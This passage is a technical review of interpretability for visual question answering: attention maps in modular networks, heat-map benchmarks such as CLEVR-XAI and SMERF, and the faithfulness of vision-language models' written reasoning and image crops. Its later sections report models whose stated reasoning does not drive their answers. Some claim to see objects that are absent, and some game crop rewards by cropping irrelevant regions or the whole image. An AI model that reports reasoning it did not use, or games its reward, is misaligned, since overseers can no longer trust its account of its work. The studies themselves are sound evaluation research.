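TbD-net can be explained without gradients because its modules pass attention maps to one another until the last stages of a question. A viewer can therefore see exactly what one module passes to the next. Each value in a map lies between 0 and 1 independently of the others, so if an image contains two cars, both can get the full value of 1. With a softmax over the image, the two cars would split the attention and get half each.

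Mascharka and colleagues compared the attention maps of modules that detect a property, such as "metal", with the true objects in 1,000 new images. Recall was 0.86 but precision was 0.41, mainly because the maps contained faint attention on the background. This did little harm to the answers, since later modules could ignore regions without objects. Adding a small penalty for attention raised recall to 0.92 and precision to 0.90, and a finer grid then raised them to 0.99 and 0.98. With both changes, accuracy on CLEVR rose from 98.7% to 99.1%.

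These figures do not cover the modules for relations such as "left of", which Mascharka and colleagues illustrate only with examples. The module that turns a map into an answer produces many channels, so nobody can view its output as a map. For the gray-block question, the last step from the sphere to "yes" would remain hidden.

The maps were useful for finding which step in the network had failed, which a wrong final answer alone would not have shown. Mascharka and colleagues trained TbD-net on images in which cubes had four of the eight colours and cylinders had the other four. When they swapped the colours, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 75.4%. The map for "cube" missed a cyan cube and partly highlighted a brown cylinder, while the map for "brown" found brown objects of any shape. Measurements confirmed this pattern. After the swap, the network's chance of identifying a shape correctly fell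 from 0.90 to 0.22, while its chance of identifying a colour correctly fell only from 0.91 to 0.84.

### The Stack-NMN user study

Whether people understand a network better when they see its steps is a separate matter. Hu and colleagues compared Stack-NMN with MAC, from Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*. MAC also works in steps, but it has no named modules. It repeats one kind of cell, 12 times in its standard version, and each cell has three parts:

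1. The control unit emphasises some words of the question.
2. The read unit uses those words and the previous result to compute an attention map over the image.
3. The write unit combines what the read unit extracted with the previous result and stores it in memory.

In one example, MAC's attention moved from a green ball to a red cylinder on its left and then to a yellow cylinder, as the question required. It skipped other red objects that did not fit the question. Hudson and Manning take such examples as strong evidence that the network follows relations from object to object, but they did not measure how often its maps were right. The memory that carries results between steps is a list of 512 numbers, so the attention maps show only part of what each step passes on. Stack-NMN instead stores the maps as the results of its steps.

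Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the attention maps and emphasised words for each step and, for Stack-NMN, the module names. In the first task, they rated how well they could follow the reasoning in 200 examples per model, from 1 (unclear) to 4 (clear). In the second, they saw 100 successes and 100 failures per model, without the final answer, and predicted whether the model had answered correctly, where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

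| Model | Clarity | Accuracy at predicting failure | 95% confidence interval | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN with expert layouts | 3.47 | 0.545 | 0.476 to 0.614 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN without expert layouts | 3.33 | 0.625 | 0.558 to 0.692 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 0.565 | 0.496 to 0.634 | 98.9% |

People found both versions of Stack-NMN much clearer than MAC. This may be partly because MAC always showed 12 steps, while Stack-NMN used fewer on average. In the prediction test, however, only the version without expert layouts clearly beat chance, and the version that people found clearest had the lowest score. Greater clarity therefore did not mean better predictions, which is what one would expect if clarity measures plausibility.

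Hu and colleagues suspect that training on expert layouts teaches the network to display a sensible layout that doesn't reflect how it solves the problem. Without such training, the layout only has to help produce the right answer. This explanation is reasonable, but the study doesn't establish it. The two versions differ by 0.08, and the 95% margin for that difference is about 0.10 if the samples are independent, so the difference could be due to chance.

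The prediction tasks may also have differed in difficulty. MAC got only 1.1% of CLEVR's questions wrong, and according to Hudson and Manning most of its errors involved off-by-one counts or objects hidden behind others. Such errors are probably hard to spot in an attention map. The version of Stack-NMN without expert layouts got 7% wrong, and its failures may have been more obvious.

More importantly for the objection, no group in the study saw a single post-hoc heat map as the explanation. The study compares two ways of showing several steps, so it does not test whether several maps are better than one. It also had no group predict failures from the image and question alone, so it does not measure how much the maps added.

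Other studies tested single maps, though on everyday questions with different models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no significant benefit from attention maps or Grad-CAM. Similarly, people in Ray and colleagues' study correctly predicted whether a model was right 57.18% of the time without an explanation and 56.87% with an attention map. They tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted relevant regions, which the truck example shows is a mistake.

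Ray and colleagues then added an "error map". They trained a second network to predict when the VQA model would fail and used Grad-CAM to highlight the regions behind that prediction. People shown both maps were right about 60% of the time. In one version, their accuracy at recognising wrong answers rose from 49.31% to 60.42%, but their accuracy at recognising right ones fell from 64.02% to 59.53%. The second network alone predicted failures with about 70% accuracy, so people would have been right more often if they had simply followed its predictions.

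These results fit the claim that a single map leaves out information people need to judge an answer. They do not show that a sequence of maps would supply that information. Comparing the 57% here with the 62.5% in the Stack-NMN study would be misleading because the questions, models and failure rates differed.

Hu and colleagues also noted that the most accurate model was the least clear, which fits the common intuition that interpretability reduces accuracy. That trade-off is now mainly of historical interest. TbD-net reached 99.1% accuracy in the same year with most of its steps visible, though it needed expert layouts for training.

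### Modules that do another module's work

The name of a module describes what its designers intended, but training usually rewards only the final answer. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules do what their names suggest. They used NLVR2, a dataset in which a network sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. For "All the dogs are black", the layout is

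`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

In their example, one dog was not black, and the network correctly answered "false". But `find[dogs]` had missed one of the dogs, because it was already doing some of the filtering meant for `filter[black]`. Someone who read only the layout would wrongly believe the network had first found all the dogs.

To measure how common this is, experts drew boxes around the objects that each module should select in 536 examples. The researchers compared these with the boxes the modules selected, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect match. All the networks received the correct layout, so any mismatch came from the modules.

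| Version of the network | Answer accuracy | F1 for the modules |
|---|---|---|
| `count` has access to image features | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` only adds up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` merges overlapping boxes | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Merging, and each module sees only its own words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Merging, and separate training for `find` and `filter` | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Merging, with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |
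| Best possible with the available boxes | – | 0.89 |

The most accurate version had by far the least faithful modules. Its `count` module could use the image features to decide which objects to count, so the earlier modules did not have to select them correctly. In one case, `count` gave the right answer, three, although `find` had given most boxes meaningless probabilities. A simpler `count` module can use only the selection it receives, so training has to improve that selection.

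Information can leak between words in a similar way. The language part of the network gives each word a representation that also reflects its neighbours, so "car" in "red car" may already carry the colour. The `find` module can then select only red cars, which leaves `filter[red]` with nothing to remove. In one example, the sentence mentioned llamas eating, and `find[llamas]` selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because none were eating. Hiding the other words fixed the error.

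The best version raised F1 from 0.11 to 0.47, still far from 0.89, and lost 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Its `find` module did especially badly on rare objects, scoring 0.05 for safety pins compared with 0.71 for dogs. More faithful modules did not help the visual networks generalise to longer or unfamiliar layouts, where the least faithful version tended to do best. In a similar network for text, however, training the modules on their intended outputs raised performance on new types of question from 32.3 to 78.3 on a 100-point scale.

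Subramanian and colleagues did not test Stack-NMN, and CLEVR's simple objects are much easier to find than safety pins. TbD-net's scores on CLEVR show that modules can produce nearly perfect maps of such objects. But Stack-NMN's `answer` module resembles the flexible `count` module, because both work from image features under a map. In the gray-block example, `answer` also receives the words "any spheres", so it could check for spheres itself, and `filter` would not need to remove the cylinder.

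Even correct maps at every step do not prove that later modules use them. With a modular network, one can test this by changing a map while the network runs. In the gray-block scene, one could replace the block's map with a map of sphere A after step 1. Nothing lies to the left of A, so the answer should change from "yes" to "no". If the network still answers "yes", the later steps do not depend on the block's position in the way the layout suggests.

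## CLEVR-XAI, heat maps scored against the objects a question needs

In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested heat maps on questions with several sub-tasks by checking how much of each map fell on the objects that a question requires. Hu and colleagues did not measure how heat maps behave on such questions. The CLEVR-XAI benchmark has 10,000 CLEVR-style images and about 140,000 questions. The test leaves the image and the network unchanged, whereas deletion tests alter the image and randomisation tests alter the network.

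### From programs to masks

A mask marks the pixels of the objects relevant to a question. Since software renders the scenes, Arras and colleagues could get exact outlines by rendering each scene again with the lights off and every object in its own colour. The program behind each question determines which objects belong in the mask.

For the 39,761 simple questions this is easy. A question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" has one target object, and the mask contains only that object. The 100,000 complex questions have programs of up to 24 functions, and there is no single right way to choose the relevant objects. Arras and colleagues therefore made four masks:

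- *Unique* contains the objects returned by the function `unique`.
- *Unique First-non-empty* adds the last non-empty set of objects that the program produces before the answer.
- *Union* contains every object that any function returns, apart from `scene`, which returns everything.
- *All Objects* ignores the question and leaves out only the background.

The scene for the question about spheres to the left of the small gray block contained a large red sphere (A), a small gray cylinder (B), the small gray block (C), a large gray cube (D) and a small green sphere (E).

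| Mask | Objects | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | C | `unique` returns the block |
| Unique First-non-empty | A, C | The last filter returns sphere A |
| Union | A, B, C, E | The size filter returns B, C and E, and `relate` returns A and B |
| All Objects | A, B, C, D, E | Everything except the background |

Sphere E is in the Union mask only because it is small, which has nothing to do with the answer. About a tenth of the complex questions have no Unique mask. One sample question from Johnson and colleagues, "How many objects are either small cylinders or red things?", never singles out one object.

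### Mass accuracy and rank accuracy

Arras and colleagues score each map in two ways:

mass accuracy = (sum of the scores inside the mask) / (sum of all scores)

rank accuracy = (number of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie inside the mask) / K

K is the number of pixels in the mask. Here is a map of 12 pixels, with an asterisk on the four that belong to the mask:

```
0   8*  5*  2
0   4*  1*  6
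2   0   2   0
```

The scores inside the mask add up to 18 and all the scores to 30, so mass accuracy is 0.60. The four highest scores are 8, 6, 5 and 4, and all but the 6 are inside the mask, so rank accuracy is 0.75. If the 6 were a 60, mass accuracy would drop to 18/84 ≈ 0.21, but rank accuracy would stay at 0.75. A map can do well on either measure without covering the whole object, as long as most of the score or most of the top pixels fall on it.

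Most methods give each pixel three scores, one per colour, which must be combined into a single positive number. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining them, and adding up the squares usually gave the best mass accuracy. Squaring favours maps whose peaks are in the right place. In the toy map it would raise mass accuracy from 0.60 to 106/154 ≈ 0.69 and leave rank accuracy unchanged. Grad-CAM already produces one positive score per pixel, so its maps were not squared, which puts it at some disadvantage on mass accuracy. Rank accuracy does not have this problem, and researchers still use it. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies it to larger vision networks.

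### A Relation Network and ten tuned methods

The network under test is a Relation Network, a design that Santoro, Raposo and colleagues (2017), in *A simple neural network module for relational reasoning*, introduced. It treats each cell of its final feature maps as a possible object and examines the cells in pairs:

answer scores = f( Σᵢⱼ g(oᵢ, oⱼ, q) )

Here oᵢ and oⱼ are the activations at two cells, q is an LSTM's summary of the question, and f and g are small networks. In the version Arras and colleagues trained, four convolutional layers reduce a 128 × 128 pixel image to 7 × 7 cells, which makes 49 × 49 = 2,401 ordered pairs. In the gray-block scene, g could check in a single step that one cell contains a sphere, that another contains the small gray block, and that the sphere is on the left, so a Relation Network does not have to find the block first, as CLEVR's program does.

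This network answered 93.3% of CLEVR's test questions correctly, compared with 95.5% for the original. It was right on 98.2% of the simple questions. On the complex questions, accuracy ranged from 72.2% to 93.0% for the types that involve counting and from 94.2% to 98.3% for the others.

Arras and colleagues compared ten methods, or eleven if Excitation Backprop counts separately from LRP. They chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself, by taking whichever gave the best score on the simple questions, and then kept those settings for the complex ones. The choice made a large difference:

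- Integrated Gradients had a mass accuracy of only 0.27 with a black baseline, compared with 0.71 when the baseline was the average colour of the training images.
- SmoothGrad and VarGrad would have lost at least 0.10 with the settings that SmoothGrad's inventors recommend.
- LRP did very poorly with the ε-rule in every layer, although that rule works well for text. The best version used the positive-only rule in the hidden layers and a special rule for the pixels.

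The published scores are therefore closer to each method's best than to what a user without masks would get. Excitation Backprop is a partial exception, as it applies the positive-only rule everywhere and has little to tune. Samek also helped invent LRP, the top-scoring method. In *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, an announcement from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute behind the project, he says the team was "extremely happy" with LRP's result. The data and code are public, so other groups can check the result.

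### Results on simple and complex questions

The table covers only questions that the network answered correctly. For the complex questions it also leaves out counting.

| Method | Simple, mass | Simple, rank | Complex with Unique mask, mass | Complex with Unique mask, rank | Complex with Union mask, mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
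| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gradient times Input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
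| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

The simple and complex columns are not quite comparable, because the masks differ in size. The average target of a simple question covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, and the average Unique mask covers 837. A map that spread its score evenly over the image would get a mass accuracy of about 0.03 on the simple questions and 0.05 with the Unique mask. If it spread its score evenly over only the objects, it would get roughly 0.16 and 0.32. The larger masks may be why Guided Backpropagation scores higher on the complex questions.

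LRP and Integrated Gradients score far above those levels in both cases, so their maps pick out particular objects depending on the question. This counts against the broad version of the objection, that heat maps stop being informative once a question has several sub-tasks.

Grad-CAM scores very poorly, which Arras and colleagues attribute to its averaging of gradients over each feature map. The coarse grid probably contributes too. Each of the 49 cells covers about 330 pixels, while a small target object covers 189 on average, so a Grad-CAM map cannot be confined to a small object even when it peaks in the right cell. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, matching the plain gradient. Grad-CAM might therefore score better on a network with finer feature maps.

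In two examples, the maps could also separate mistakes where the network picked the wrong object from those where it misread the right one. Asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball, the network answered "brown", and every method gave the ball a mass accuracy of zero. The maps suggest that the network had used a small brown cylinder instead. In the other example, it called a red ball "brown", but LRP put 88% of its score on the correct ball.

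### Order, operation and the missing questions

Each mask merges objects from different steps of the program, so the benchmark never tests whether a map shows which object came first or what the network did with it. For the same image, "What colour is the sphere to the left of the block?" and "What size is the sphere to the left of the block?" have identical masks, so swapping their heat maps would not change the average score.

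Even as tests of location, the masks have odd consequences. Suppose three maps for the gray-block question each divide their score equally among the objects they highlight:

| Objects highlighted | Unique (C) | Unique First-non-empty (A, C) | Union (A, B, C, E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block C and sphere A | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Block C only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spheres A and E | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The map of the block alone gets perfect mass accuracy with every mask, although it omits the sphere that makes the answer "yes". The map of the block and the sphere gets only 0.5 with the strictest mask. A network that takes the shortcut of detecting spheres anywhere would probably produce the last map, which gets a perfect score with the Union mask. Rank accuracy would penalise some of these omissions, since a map of one object can't cover a mask of two objects.

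A good result on CLEVR-XAI thus depends on which mask is used for scoring. *AGOP as Explanation* (2026), which proposes a new attribution method, reports scores with the All Objects mask. These scores measure only whether a map avoids the background, and Integrated Gradients already reaches a mass accuracy of 0.97 with that mask.

Arras and colleagues also dropped all counting questions, about a third of the complex set, because the network was less accurate on them. They dropped existence questions with the answer "no" as well, because the mask can be wrong for these. If sphere A were missing from the gray-block scene, the last filter would return nothing, and the last non-empty set would be cylinder B, the only object to the left of the block. The mask would then contain B and C, but the answer is "no" because of something that isn't there, so no region of the image is the right place to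 highlight. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing methods, but they remove questions on which a single heat map seems least likely to be enough.

### The conflict with the randomisation tests

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation tests described earlier, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. CLEVR-XAI ranks the two methods that failed above the two that passed. Its results also contradict the remove-and-retrain test of Hooker and colleagues, where Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than a random ranking.

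Arras and colleagues think the other tests are too far from the prediction one wants to explain. Those tests change the network or the images, so the results may partly reflect the change. Their own test changes neither, but that doesn't by itself establish that Guided Backpropagation depends on the network's weights.

The design of the Relation Network gives a better argument that Guided Backpropagation was doing more than tracing edges in this network. The question enters only after the last convolutional layer, so the convolutional layers respond to the image in the same way whichever object the question is about. Guided Backpropagation nevertheless put 58% of its score on the target and 72% on all objects together, so about four-fifths of the score that fell on objects fell on the right one. An even spread over the objects would have put about a sixth there. The information about which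 object to highlight must therefore have come back through the trained layers above the convolutional ones.

That fits the objection of Yona and Greenfeld, whose modified tasks also included irrelevant content that the map should leave out. The plain gradient may also have benefited from the reward for noise that Binder and colleagues, including Samek, identified. The results of both kinds of test can be valid because they measure different things. A method may locate the relevant object when the network is trained, yet give the user no sign when the weights are random.

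Network depth could also matter. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf argued in 2020 that LRP and Guided Backpropagation lose information about the higher layers as they work back towards the input. Arras and colleagues saw no sign of this in their 12-layer network but allow that the effect may dominate in much deeper ones. Running the randomisation test on the same Relation Network would help to settle the matter, but they do not report doing so. Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

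### SMERF and reasoning of known complexity

CLEVR-XAI assumes that a network relies on the objects in the mask. Arras and colleagues checked this with questions about colour, where the answer is visible only on the object itself, and the scores hardly changed (0.87 for LRP, 0.70 for Integrated Gradients). They had no such check for relations between objects, but editing the image could provide one. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) keeps an example in its test set only if editing the region that experts marked changes the model's answer.

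Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, went further by setting in advance the reasoning a network should learn. Their framework, SMERF, generates small black images that may contain a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. The labels follow a rule, and the researchers verify that the network has learned it by testing it on new images with every combination of objects. In one of the seven rules, the small box determines which other object matters. If the small box is present, the label is 1 when the large box is also present and 0 when it isn't. If the small box is absent, the label is 0 for the letter A and 1 for B.

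| Objects in the image | Label | Objects a map should highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Small box, large box, letter A | 1 | Both boxes |
| Large box, letter A | 0 | The letter |

Removing the small box shifts the correct map from the boxes to the letter. Kim and colleagues measured the share of the score that fell on the relevant objects, which is the same as mass accuracy, and counted a method as successful if that share was above 0.5.

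When the network used a single object, most methods passed on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Deconvnet and Guided Backpropagation did not. Every method did worse on the five rules that involve several objects. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached 0.5 on average, and Grad-CAM fell further. Only one version of LRP succeeded on every combination of objects for any of these rules. Integrated Gradients highlighted practically all the objects whatever the rule, so its maps could not have shown a user which rule the network followed.

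The results were similar for two larger networks and worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background. Extra objects also reduced the relevant object's share of the score, even when the rule was simple.

LRP and Integrated Gradients are among the better methods in both SMERF and CLEVR-XAI, but the two benchmarks give different results for Guided Backpropagation. They differ more in how far scores fall as the reasoning gets harder. On CLEVR-XAI, LRP lost 0.03 between simple and complex questions, helped by larger masks, while in SMERF the drop was severe. The masks may account for much of this difference, since CLEVR-XAI has none that move from one object to another when a third object disappears. SMERF's networks also receive no question, so nothing in the input identifies the objects that matter. SMERF's images are very artificial, but it tests the objection to heat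 maps more directly, and its results are less reassuring. Like CLEVR-XAI, it cannot score the role of an absent object. In the table's second row, the network uses the letter because there is no small box, but a map can highlight only the letter.

### Training heat maps to match human ones

One could train a network until its maps cover the objects a question needs. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Taking a HINT*, using human maps from the blurred-image experiment described earlier. Their method, HINT, takes the gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to each region of the image, ranks the regions by gradient, and compares that ranking with the human one. For each pair in the wrong order, the training penalty grows by the difference between the two gradients. If people ranked a bat above the grass but the gradients were 0.2 for the bat and 0.5 for the grass,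 the pair would add 0.3 to the penalty.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, which rearranges the VQAv2 dataset so that the common answers differ between training and testing. The usual answer to "What sport…?" might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in the test, so a network that ignores the image does badly. HINT raised accuracy from 39.49% to 46.73% with human maps for only 6% of the training data. Applying the same penalty to the network's attention weights had no such effect. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that the network had become right for the right reasons, but the rank correlation between its maps and the human ones had risen only from 0.007 to 0.06.

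Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with wrong maps.

| Training on VQA-CP | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No maps | 84.0% | 40.1% |
| HINT with human maps | 73.9% | 48.2% |
| HINT with inverted human maps | 71.2% | 48.0% |
| HINT with random maps, new ones in every pass | 71.9% | 48.1% |
| No maps, with a penalty for giving any answer a high score | 75.7% | 48.2% |

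The differences between human, inverted and random maps were not statistically significant. A related method by Wu and Mooney gave the same result. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gain to the drop in training accuracy. Any of these penalties partly reduces the network's reliance on which answers were common in training, which helps when the common answers change. HINT with human maps produced somewhat better maps than the alternatives, but for 70% of its correct answers, the region with the largest gradient was not among the three most relevant.

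The training data may be part of the problem. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) found that in GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, the usual method of matching regions to relevant objects marks an average of 5.4 objects as relevant when only 2.6 are.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VISFIS*, showed that correct maps can help. Besides matching maps, they trained the network to answer correctly from the relevant regions alone, to have low confidence when shown only irrelevant ones, and to give irrelevant regions no importance. On a test set whose common answers differed from those in training, using CLEVR-XAI's masks raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%. Random masks lowered it to 33.3%, so the content of the masks mattered this time. On LXMERT, a stronger network, the gain was only about one percentage point.

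The finished network's maps agreed with the masks less well than the untreated network's, with rank correlations of 0.23 and 0.29, so the improvement did not come from maps that agreed better with the masks. Ying and colleagues then looked at about four million predictions. When a map was faithful by the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, its agreement with the mask strongly predicted whether the answer was right. The chance of a right answer was about 90% at the highest agreement and about 12.5% at the lowest. For unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy.

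## Written reasoning steps in vision-language models

Many current vision-language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Asked about spheres to the left of the small gray block, such a model might write that the block is near the middle of the picture and that a red sphere and a gray cylinder lie to its left, so the answer is "yes". This chain of thought gives the order of the steps, the relation between the objects and the intermediate result, which a single heat map leaves out. Some models also crop and enlarge parts of the image while reasoning, so the reader gets a series of regions along with the text.

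### How a model produces the steps

The model converts the image into a sequence of vectors, adds the question, and generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Each new token depends on everything before it, including the text that the model has already written. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEyes*, trained a model to add crops to this sequence:

1. The model writes some reasoning and then either an answer or the coordinates of a rectangle.
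2. If it writes coordinates, a program cuts that rectangle out of the original image and enlarges it.
3. The program appends the crop to the sequence, and the model continues writing.

The full image stays in the sequence throughout. Pixel-Reasoner (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works in much the same way.

The model produces this kind of trace before the answer and can use it to compute the answer, so the trace is not a post-hoc explanation in the strict sense. The text generators trained on human justifications received the answer first. Readers still use both to find out why the model answered as it did. Writing the trace first does not guarantee that it affects the answer. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, point out that a model's internal features may also lead straight to the answer. The written steps would then justify an answer that the model would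 have given anyway.

### Wrong crops and wrong words

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested whether DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner depend on their traces. They used V* Bench, which asks about small objects in high-resolution photographs, and HR-Bench, which has even larger images in 4K and 8K versions. In one experiment they shifted and rescaled each crop until its overlap with the original crop (IoU) was below a threshold such as 0.1, and left the text unchanged. In the other they kept the crops and had the language model GPT-4o insert a mistake in the text. The table covers only questions for which the model made a crop, and the changes are in percentage points.

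| Model and benchmark | Normal accuracy | Change with wrong crops | Change with mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes, V* Bench | 89.00% | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 4K | 76.25% | −0.75 | −13.25 |
| DeepEyes, HR-Bench 8K | 70.75% | +0.12 | −9.00 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, V* Bench | 87.43% | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 4K | 76.06% | −0.14 | −4.51 |
| Pixel-Reasoner, HR-Bench 8K | 73.72% | −0.55 | −3.16 |

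All six changes from mistakes in the text were statistically significant, and none of the changes from wrong crops were. Replacing the crops with random noise had equally little effect. Many answers could change in opposite directions and still average out to near zero, so Liu and colleagues also counted every answer that switched between right and wrong. Mistakes in the text still changed more answers than wrong crops did.

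However, the text experiment was more severe than the crop experiment. GPT-4o was instructed to replace every mention of the right answer with a wrong option from the question. If a cart is green and "black" is another option, every "green" becomes "black". A misplaced crop usually shows nothing that supports "black". A crop of a black cart would be a fairer comparison, so the table probably exaggerates how much more the models rely on text than on crops. Even with the altered text, DeepEyes answered about 76% of the V* Bench questions correctly, so its answers often contradicted the altered reasoning.

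### Relevance and sufficiency

Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the crops. A crop is relevant if it supports the model's answer, and the crops together are sufficient if GPT-4o can answer the question correctly from them and their coordinates alone. The sufficiency measure described at the start instead uses the score of the network under study. On V* Bench, GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones in about 90% of cases.

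| Model | Relevant, V* | Relevant, 4K | Relevant, 8K | Sufficient, V* | Sufficient, 4K | Sufficient, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 50.0% | 38.1% | 24.5% | 59.4% | 44.1% | 25.8% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 26.2% | 32.4% | 21.9% | 41.0% | 41.6% | 34.0% |
| Model with the new reward | 61.3% | 37.5% | 29.3% | 75.9% | 51.4% | 44.7% |

The averages combine very different results for different types of question. On V* Bench, DeepEyes's crops were sufficient 85.4% of the time for questions about one object's attributes, but only 19.4% of the time for questions about the spatial relation between objects. DeepEyes made about one crop per question, and on V* Bench that crop covered an average of 0.7% of the image, so it would seldom contain two objects that are far apart. DeepEyes still answered 86.8% of the relation questions correctly, presumably from the full image. For these questions,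 the crops usually showed less of the evidence than a good heat map would.

A sufficient crop may also have no effect on the answer. On the attribute questions, where most crops were sufficient, replacing the crops with wrong ones lowered DeepEyes's accuracy by only 0.87 points.

### What the training rewarded

Liu and colleagues blame the training. DeepEyes learned by reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely, as in the training of the bird-sentence generator. Its reward was

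R = accuracy + format + bonus for a correct answer with at least one crop

Pixel-Reasoner's reward included a "curiosity" bonus for using crops on questions where its responses seldom did so. Su and colleagues added it because the model otherwise learned to stop cropping. Two responses that correctly answer that a cart is green earn the same bonus, even if one cropped the cart and the other cropped the sky. Su and colleagues also warned that many training questions did not require a crop, which allowed the model to ignore what the crops showed.

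To test their explanation, Liu and colleagues trained the same starting model with different rewards. When they rewarded only accuracy and format, 28.8% of V* Bench responses had sufficient crops. Adding the curiosity bonus lowered this share to 7.9%. This is good evidence that rewarding a model just for cropping can make its crops worse.

Their own reward is

R = accuracy + format + 0.5 × s × m

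Here s is 1 if another vision-language model can answer correctly from the crops alone, and 0 otherwise. The factor m favours small crops. It is the average amount of cropped image data across a group of responses to the same question, divided by the amount in the response being scored, and capped at 2. If three responses use 100, 200 and 300 image tokens, the average is 200, so m is 2, 1 and about 0.67 respectively. Without m, the model learned to select the entire image as its crop, twice per question.

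The sufficiency scores in the table are higher partly because the model was trained for almost exactly that measure, though with a different judge. Replacing the crops is a more independent test. This lowered the new model's accuracy by a significant 3.66 points on V* Bench, but the average drops of 0.63 and 1.66 points on the two versions of HR-Bench were not significant. Mistakes in the text lowered accuracy by about 17 points on all three benchmarks. The new reward therefore produced much better crops but made the answers only slightly more dependent on them.

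### Ignoring a bad crop can be sensible

A careful model could notice that a crop shows the wrong place, ignore it and look again at the full image, which is still available. Its accuracy would hardly change, and neither would the accuracy of a model that never uses its crops. Reading what the model writes after it receives the crop can distinguish the two cases.

In tests on V* Bench, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection*, replaced the model's first crop with one that either was centred on the target object or did not contain it.

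| Model | Wrote that it saw the target when it was absent | Wrote that it did not see the target when it was present |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 56.9% | 2.3% |
| CodeV | 0.7% | 87.9% |

DeepEyes was clearly not rejecting bad crops, since it described the target as visible almost regardless of what the crop showed. Pixel-Reasoner may have been rejecting them in some of its answers. CodeV usually wrote that the target was missing from a correct crop, even though its training had rewarded it for cropping the right region, so this reward evidently does not teach a model to report what the crop shows.

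When Zhao and colleagues repeated DeepEyes's training, the model's accuracy on V* Bench without crops rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, while the rate at which it reported absent targets as visible rose from 51.7% to 100%. They suspect that the model learned to ignore crops because it could answer more and more training questions without them. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' account, since a reward for correct answers cannot penalise a useless crop if the model can answer correctly without it.

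Zhao and colleagues therefore trained a new model on questions for which the right crop raised the current model's accuracy. It correctly recognised whether the target was present 94.5% of the time, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes. But they also trained it on questions whose target they had hidden, teaching it to call these unanswerable, which may account for part of the gain.

Other models depend on their crops. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) replaced every crop with a random part of the same image while the model was working, so that the model could react and request another crop. The table shows accuracy on V* Bench.

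| Model | Without crops | With its own crops | With random crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% |

Mini-o3 and Qwen3-VL-8B often wrote that the crop did not match their request and then requested another, and many runs reached the crop limit this way. Accuracy remained well below normal even when the researchers forced an answer at that point. Both models did far worse than with no crops at all, so the drop in accuracy reflects more than the loss of useful evidence. A model that detects bad crops can lose more accuracy in this test than one that never detects them.

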